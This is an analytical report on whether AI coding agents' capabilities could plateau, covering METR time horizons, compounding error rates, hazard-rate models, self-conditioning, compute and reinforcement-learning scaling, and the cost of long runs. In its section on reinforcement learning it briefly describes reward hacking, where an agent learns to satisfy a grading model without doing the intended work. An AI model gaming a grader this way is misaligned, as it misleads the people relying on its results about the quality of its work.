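# Which capabilities of AI coding systems could plateau, and what evidence would show a stall

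## What a plateau in AI software engineering would mean

A coding agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly reading files, running commands and editing code. Such agents have become much better at software engineering within a few years, but it is unclear whether every part of that skill will keep improving. A capability plateaus when it stops improving despite continued work to improve it. Software engineering draws on many capabilities, so one could plateau while the others keep improving.

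Forecasters care about a plateau because many expect coding agents to speed up the development of the next AI systems. The Indian Express reported in November 2026 (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found the AI company Anthropic making roughly two years of progress in one, with AI behind most of the acceleration. If agents stopped improving at one necessary part of AI development, people would have to keep doing that part, and their speed would limit overall progress.

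### One session of a coding agent

On its own, a language model can only return text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, manages its context and runs its commands. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it repeats the process using the new error message.

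*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, works. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One tool lets the model write a plan and revise it as it works. The turn ends when the model returns a final message, which can be hundreds of tool calls later.

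The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the window fills up, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost when this happens. An agent some hours into a job is therefore working partly from a condensed record of its earlier work. Because the harness affects what the model sees, a score measures the two together, and a gain or a stall can come from either.

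### The work beyond writing code

The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, the profession's standard guide, divides the field into 18 areas. Software construction is closest to what outsiders call programming. The others include requirements, architecture, testing, operations, maintenance, security and economics.

By each of the estimates below, an agent that wrote new features flawlessly would still leave a good deal of a developer's job to somebody else. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, 12% on communication and meetings, and 9% on debugging. The exact shares deserve little weight because they are self-reported, come from one company, and predate today's agents, and only about 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers. The shares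 also depend on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study that observed 78 professionals for 3,148 hours and found that they spent around 58% of their time understanding programs. It also cites a survey in which coding took more than 60% of working time, but that figure included debugging and refactoring (rewriting working code to make it easier to maintain).

### Capabilities that could stop rising

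The first capability that could plateau is keeping a long project coherent. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant owner who needs a database for customers, a rewards programme and stock. Somebody has to decide early whether customer reviews get their own table or become a field in the customer record. That choice will affect how hard it is to add a new feature months later, and the agent that made it has to keep to it or know when to abandon it.

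Debugging includes recovering from one's own errors. Suppose a web shop's checkout page shows a total that is one cent too high because the agent changed a rounding rule forty steps earlier. A capable agent traces the fault to that edit and reverses it, while a weaker one subtracts a cent at the end. Some errors surface later. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists security holes and sudden slowdowns among the failures that often appear only under realistic loads.

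Maintenance is the skill of changing the same code many times without making it harder to change. The web shop adds discount codes in March, gift cards in May and a second currency in July, and every change passes its tests. But if each change also adds another copy of the price calculation, the next change will take a day instead of an hour. Gu and colleagues report that models tend to repeat existing code where a human programmer would reuse it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of decline over repeated changes.

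Reliability is the share of attempts at a given kind of task that succeed. For unattended work, differences at the high end matter most. An agent that processes a firm's invoices every night with 95% reliability fails about one night in twenty, so someone has to check its work every morning. Raising its reliability to 99% would eliminate four out of five failures, leaving about one night in a hundred. Agents could keep solving harder problems some of the time without ever making that improvement on easy ones.

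An agent also has to understand what the user wants. Gu and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for a personal academic website. The student expects it to list publications and contact details without having to say so, but a sensible contractor would ask whether to include grades. Gu and colleagues observed that models rarely ask for clarification. *Agentic AI for Software* (2025) treats working out the developer's intent as the core difficulty of software engineering.

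The last candidate for a plateau is judging quality that tests don't check. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a user asking for a like button and an agent that reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. A test can confirm that a click raises the count by one, but a person has to judge whether the button is in the right place on the page and whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

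A verifiable task is one whose success a program can check, for example by running tests. A judgment task is one whose quality a person must assess, or whose quality becomes known only much later. Most real jobs mix the two, and so do the six capabilities. Good maintenance, for example, needs a great deal of judgment. The distinction still matters for a plateau because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some criterion and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, raises this concern. But METR's David Rein argues in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that if the training methods are general, developers may find it relatively easy to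 extend them from software to a broader range of tasks. How far the methods do carry over is unsettled, and Rein presents it as such.

### Level and rate of change

It is easy to mistake a weak capability for a stalled one. Here are two imaginary systems, with the share of tasks that each completes:

| Release | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% |
| Second | 80% | 20% |
| Third | 80% | 40% |
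| Fourth | 80% | 80% |

Suppose System A scores 80% in each of four releases, while System B scores 10%, 20%, 40% and then 80%. Only A shows a stall, though B scores lower until the fourth release. At the second release, A is the better tool to choose, even though B shows no sign of a plateau.

A stall is a flattening in a series of measurements, and it may or may not reflect a plateau. A's four equal scores could mean that its developers tried hard to improve it and failed, or that a fifth of the tasks are impossible. B's score cannot double again at the fifth release, however much its abilities improve, because it would have to complete 160% of the tasks.

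One way round this ceiling is to measure the length of tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another is given). METR has people with the relevant skills attempt a range of tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the system on the same tasks, from very short ones it nearly always completes to long ones it mostly fails, and estimates the length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the system has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. It is not a measure of how long the system can run unattended. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in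 March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The rate of change is usually expressed as a doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best systems to double.

The doubling time of AI time horizons can be known more accurately than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The available data could not show whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes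 is much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A change in the doubling time can therefore come partly from which part of the scale the systems are crossing.

Public arguments often mix claims about the level of capability with claims about its growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes two complaints about forecasts built on METR's chart. The first, about level, is that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks suggest. The second is that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predict. Only the second is relevant to whether progress has stalled, and it describes slower growth than predicted rather than no growth.

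The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. It depends less on the ceiling of any one test than an ordinary score does. But it also blends many abilities, so gains in mathematics, for example, could hide a plateau in software maintenance.

### What can look like a plateau

Several things can flatten a series, or hide a gain, while the underlying capability still has room to rise.

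- A benchmark may be saturated or broken. Saturation sets in when strong systems all score near the practical maximum, so that the scores no longer tell them apart: Lee notes that errors in about 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, hold honest scores to around 93%, and in coding the best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real projects.
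- A measurement may have reached its upper limit. The hardest tasks in METR's earlier suite took people about 30 hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours; Newsroom America reports that METR has since added far longer tasks, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, still describe the capabilities as getting harder to measure.
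- A company may pause on purpose, as in the training pauses of 2026, or finish a model and keep it in-house. Either leaves a gap in a chart of public releases, and METR's investigation of Anthropic covered several recent models that the public had never seen.
- Computing power may run short. A company without enough chips to train and run its next model will deliver smaller or later gains even if its methods work as well as before.
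- Human bottlenecks can hide a gain, since people still review and release much of what agents write: Hao He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that the load per reviewer roughly doubled at one company. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, blame such bottlenecks for a gap that IT Brew sums up as 741% more lines of code against 20% more software releases.

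The shortage of computing power fits least easily on this list. A shortage of a few months only delays progress, but someone waiting for a better agent could hardly tell a ten-year shortage from a plateau.

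## How small error rates could limit long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent has probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step. If the mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs one, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)^n. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step would finish a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time, while one with 99.99% accuracy would finish it 90% of the time. On a ten-step task, the same two agents would succeed 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, a difference few tests could detect.

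This arithmetic can make long tasks look hopeless for language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from assumptions similar to those in a 2023 slide deck by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They reach a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the accuracy per step, an agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s, and that number climbs steeply as p approaches 1:

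| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

Each row doubles the length of the task with only half the previous gain in accuracy. Someone who tested single steps would see accuracy level off below 100% and might mistake this for a plateau. Compounding therefore explains why long tasks are hard at a given error rate, but it doesn't predict that progress will stop. Progress would stop only if agents stopped getting better both at avoiding errors and at repairing them.

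### Catching and repairing errors

The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. If an agent repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do lasting harm, its effective error rate is e(1 − c). An agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has the same 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps as an agent with 99.99% accuracy that repairs none. Better recovery could therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times longer, even if its first attempt at each step became no more accurate.

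*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that asking a model to reconsider can also make it spoil a correct answer, and recommends counting spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. Suppose the agent above repairs nine mistakes in ten but also ruins one correct step in 1,000. Its effective error rate is then about 0.11%, and its chance of finishing drops to 33%, lower than if it had never checked its work.

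Recovery works best with feedback from outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that models relying only on their own judgment do not reliably improve their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are especially hard to self-correct. If that is right, the share of errors corrected (c) could fall as the error rate (e) falls, and some of the gain in accuracy would be lost. Coding agents have an advantage because they can run tests, but a test exposes only the faults it covers.

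Long records also make the original mistake harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measures how well models judge the individual steps of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. The models were assessing finished records rather than repairing their own work, so the result is only indirect evidence about recovery. But to recover in the web shop example, an agent would have to find the same kind of error, a faulty rounding rule from forty steps before the wrong total appeared.

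There is some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a newer model. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the newer model was much better at adapting. The comparison covers only about 30 runs per model and gives no recovery rate, so it can't show whether recovery has kept improving since.

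### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with the time a skilled person would need. His model uses a hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has occurred so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success halves with every additional h of task length, where h is the agent's 50% time horizon:

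success at length t = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

By the same formula, the horizon at any other success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would have a horizon of about 5.2 hours at 80%, 1.2 hours at 95% and 14 minutes at 99%. A user who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would therefore have to limit the agent to tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

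In this model, halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so high reliability arrives later but doesn't stall. The 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord puts that delay at about four years if horizons double every seven months; it would be a little over two years if they double every 4.3 months. METR's original paper found similar doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), which supports the idea that horizons grow together. However, its data ended in early 2025 and were too sparse to measure 95% horizons with confidence.

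The model fits some systems much better than others. Ord tested it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR's March 2026 figures for the same system were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which are also close to the model's prediction. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original task suite. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

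Noise could explain part of that gap. METR (2026) put the usual measurement error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for Opus 4.5, whose true 50% horizon might be 3.5 hours or 6.5. Even at the bottom of METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, the constant-hazard model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, longer than the measured 27, though that measurement is uncertain too. Other models show a gap as well. METR's original paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard makes them about three times shorter.

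### Why the curve is flatter than predicted

METR's results imply a flatter curve than Ord's model does, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. One possible reason is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent that has got through the first hour may have understood the problem, so it may be less likely to fail in the second.

Ord adopted this view in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard model after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one parameter, k:

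success at length t = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant. A value below 1 means that it falls during the task, and a value above 1 means that it rises. The fitted values for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little from one generation of models to the next, while the human value was about 0.37. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the choice of k makes a large difference:

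| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard (k = 1) | Horizon with falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 hours | 51 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

For Opus 4.5, k = 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. A k of about 0.48 would match the measurement. Ord had expected a more human-like value for this model and was puzzled not to find one. He also notes that METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

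The other possible reason for a flatter curve, which Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but the overall success rate falls by 16% as task length goes from zero to one hour and by only 4% from eight to nine hours, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. The mixture has a 50% horizon of about six hours and an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a single constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of almost two hours.

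Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, it is also unclear what an 80% horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss separates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the chance of success on a task picked at random. Hard tasks lower the second figure more than easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for the random one, while METR's revised suite gave 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method already comes close to the random-task figure, and a statistician who works with METR got results about twice as high as METR's own. Because these estimates differ so much, a small change in the 80% horizon between two releases means very little.

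*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why a better curve fit can't distinguish between the two explanations. A horizon curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't measure how the hazard changes during a single task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task could have produced the same curve, depending on how difficulty varies across tasks. A Weibull fit with shape parameter k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

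Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task in both of two separate runs is exactly as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same kind. Succeeding in both one-hour runs is less likely than completing the two-hour task if the hazard falls, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and more likely if the hazard rises. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's public data on individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five best models in METR's older release, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard. The newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that could be tested this way, but for none of its ten best models when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

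This removes the main support for the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. The evidence that they become more likely to fail is weaker, because it assumes that repeated runs are independent, which can't be confirmed from the data. A rising k could also mean that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need to do them.

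### Agents misled by their own errors

Controlled experiments can track the error rate over the course of a single task. Sinha and colleagues designed one in which the model doesn't have to plan or use outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

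All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. At a steady 99% accuracy, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking over the range tested.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 showed almost none of this decline. But the more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha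 and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The cause could be the reinforcement learning that teaches these models to reason, or the removal of their earlier reasoning from the prompt. Telling models without this training to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

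Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent and any single error makes the run fail, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Gemini about one per 540. A test of a few dozen steps would have given all four models nearly the same high score.

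These systems date from 2025, and the experiment that removed self-conditioning used only Qwen3. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes. It reports that a counter the model wrote out at each step stayed correct, whereas an unwritten count of rounds went wrong in another team's experiment. That suggests a harness could prevent some errors by making the agent record its place in the task. Neither paper shows whether the leading models of late 2026 still condition on their own errors, but the experiment that removed the effect in Qwen3 is a good reason not to treat it as a permanent limit.

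*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports worse results, though from nine older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In the most agent-like task, a model follows a hidden chain of links and must call a tool at each one to discover the next. Seven of the nine models completed every chain of two links. On chains of sixteen, the highest success rate was 33%. Across the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so here too the hazard rate rose within the task.

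Mittal concludes that every model must eventually collapse on a long enough task. That is true for any fixed error rate above zero, but it doesn't show that the rate will stop falling in newer models. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal projects 42% success after 8 steps and 24% after 100 from an average accuracy of 61% per step, but a single agent with that accuracy would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time (0.61^8). An average over models of very different accuracy could decline as slowly as the projections do.

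Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, while Sinha and colleagues found that removing it reduced self-conditioning. Both findings can be right if removing a record of old mistakes helps the agent but removing information it still needs does harm. Coding agents face this trade-off whenever the harness condenses a long session.

### Telling unreliability from missing knowledge

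An agent may fail a long task because it can't do one of the parts, or because it can do each part but not all of them in one run. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the failure is explained by the error rates of the separate parts compounding. Its example is a job with four independent repairs, each of which the agent completes 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. Compounding alone predicts a success rate of 0.8^4, or 41%, for the whole job. If the agent manages only 10%, something about doing the repairs in one run is making the later ones harder. The agent may be confused by a long transcript, for example, or be building on its own bad edits.

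Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means compounding explains the whole decline, and a negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it recovers from its errors. Estimating the residual precisely takes a lot of data. Even with 100 independent trials of each repair and 100 of the whole job, the shortfall in this example could plausibly be anywhere from a factor of 2 to 8.

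This position paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites a suitable comparison from ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked bugs in real software projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318, or nearly half, were on bugs that the same systems fixed when they started from correct code. The agents' own earlier changes are the likely reason for these 318 failures, though chance variation between runs must account for some of them.

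METR's data suggest that failures come more from missing ability than from random slips. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while a statistical model that treated the attempts as independent predicted about 60%. If random slips caused most failures, a system would more often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Consistent failure suggests that the system can't do something the task requires, although it could also be making the same tempting mistake every time.

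Reliability would be the limit if an agent could almost always complete each part of a job from a clean start but often failed the whole job, at a different place in each run. Correcting its errors partway through should then let it finish the job without giving it any new knowledge. An agent that lacked knowledge would keep failing at the same part, even when given that part as a separate short task.

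To show that reliability had reached a plateau, new models would have to solve harder individual problems over several releases while the length of task they complete 99% of the time stayed the same, despite efforts to raise it. Detecting this would take far more runs than most tests include, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

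## Limits from compute, training methods and cost

Error rates have fallen from one model to the next partly because companies keep spending more on chips, training and the computation used for each task. Progress could slow if this spending grows more slowly, even if long tasks pose no special obstacle.

### Slower growth in compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen to time horizons if it grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C and on A, which measures how efficiently the current algorithms use that compute:

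Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own (E). Good ideas may also become harder to find as A rises, and β sets how quickly:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too, λ/β times as fast. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They estimate this factor at about 2.8 when algorithms stay the same. Under a power law, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to fourteen.

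Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth. For example, if the doubling time rose from seven months to fourteen at the start of 2028, a milestone due in early 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in early 2032 would arrive four years late.

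Horizons keep growing exponentially in all of these projections, though at a lower rate, so none of them is a plateau. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve under the second equation, but each doubling of the horizon would take longer than the one before.

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, compute varies while the algorithms stay nearly the same. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though they had to infer the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. It flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. This may be partly because the largest Llama model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones, which was too little for its size. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays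 would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

The model's most contestable assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, because halving compute growth would still slow horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI researchers could change a great deal, but the model explicitly excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, predicted that compute limits would have a milder effect, slowing horizon growth "somewhat" while extra investment in algorithms made up part of the loss. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's later investigation of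 Anthropic found no major bottleneck, which fits those predictions better than it fits a strict compute limit.

The recent speed-up is also hard to explain with the model. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimates show OpenAI's compute growing at a fairly constant rate through 2025. Yet the doubling time for horizons fell from about seven months to about four, which in the model would require the growth rate of compute to rise by three quarters. Something other than total compute must have contributed, and the leading candidate is a change in how companies used it.

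### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

Companies first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then improve it with reinforcement learning. For coding, they give the model a problem that comes with tests and have it make many attempts. A program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely.

Software suits this method unusually well because many projects already have tests, a computer can run them in seconds, and a company can run thousands of attempts in parallel. Rewarding the web shop's agent for code that stays easy to change would be harder, because nobody knows whether the agent has succeeded until someone has changed the code many times. The company could have a second agent make twenty later changes and count the failures, but every reward would then take 21 runs instead of one. It could also ask another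 model to grade the code. That takes little computation, but the agent might learn to satisfy the grader without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. Training for maintenance is still possible, but it is slower or less trustworthy than training on bug fixes.

Even on verifiable tasks, reinforcement learning extracts little information from each attempt. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's summary of Ord's essays, contrasts it with pre-training, which gives the model feedback on every token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning marks a whole chain of reasoning right or wrong at the end. This pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 500 tokens or 500,000, so the same compute yields less information as tasks get longer.

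Reinforcement learning could still produce fast gains at first because it began as a small part of the bill. Suppose pre-training a model takes 100 units of compute and the company increases reinforcement learning tenfold with each generation:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

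The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing to the total compute a company needs to train a model. The third requires more than five times as much total compute as the previous model. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute, and it no longer gives progress the extra speed it did before.

On this account, the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about eleven times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. Models would keep that gain when growth returned to its old rate, but anyone who had extrapolated the faster trend would see a sharp slowdown.

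Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, adds that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. It also improves performance at a fixed answer length, but not by enough to drive AI progress. According to Ord, ten times as much reinforcement learning brings the same gain as three times as much computation when the model is used, so a thousandfold increase in this training would match a 27-fold increase in computation per answer. Ord also thinks pre-training scaling has stalled, which would leave increases in computation per answer as the main source of further gains from compute.

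In February 2026, Ord estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that compute for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute. Companies could then afford roughly another tenfold increase, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual compute. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with perhaps a little in 2026. But he thought METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, for reasons including new chips, better engineering and higher spending on each task.

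Releases from late 2026 show no sign of an early slowdown in coding. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own scores on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark: 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Fable is a larger class of model than Opus, so some of the gap is due to size rather than progress over time. Ord expected strong results in 2026, so these scores can't refute the forecast about 2027.

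The better reply to Ord is that if companies used reinforcement learning to speed up progress without accelerating their spending, they may find another method that does the same. Two possibilities are improved harnesses and models that keep learning while they work. But it is much harder to forecast when a discovery will happen than when a company will run out of cheap compute, so this reply weakens the case for a lasting slowdown more than the case for a temporary one.

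### What a long run costs

What a user will pay for each task can also limit an agent. The model rereads the session's history at every step, so the total text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the expense by charging much less for text the model has recently processed. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens as $8 for new input, $0.20 for repeated input and $40 for output.

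Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 200. A 500-step session then costs about $33. A 1,000-step session, which just fits into the model's context window, costs about $116, or three and a half times as much for twice as many steps. Without the discount for repeated text, the 500-step session would cost about $1,000. A harness can reduce the cost by condensing the history. If only half of the $116 sessions succeed, each success costs $232, plus the cost of paying someone to check which sessions succeeded.

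Extra spending buys better results in several ways. The model can reason for longer, run more tests or start again from scratch. If each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of success, and a test reliably identifies a correct answer, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
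| 16 | 97% |

This assumes that attempts are independent. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task usually either all succeeded or all failed, so retrying helps less in practice. Retrying doesn't help at all with a task the agent can't do, and if the task requires judgment, no test can identify the best of sixteen attempts.

A fixed token budget can make progress appear to stall. If an agent uses a million tokens for each hour of skilled human work, and evaluators stop every run at 8 million, four successive releases that could otherwise reach horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours would score 4, 8, 8 and 8. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning the later models with twice the budget. If the horizon rises, the old budget was limiting it, but if it stays at 8 hours, something else is.

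Rising budgets, by contrast, can hide a stall. Scores could improve each year because evaluators allow more tokens, while the result at any fixed price stays the same. Ord suspects that something like this accounts for part of the recent progress. In an essay summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that the dollar cost of agents' tasks may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks.

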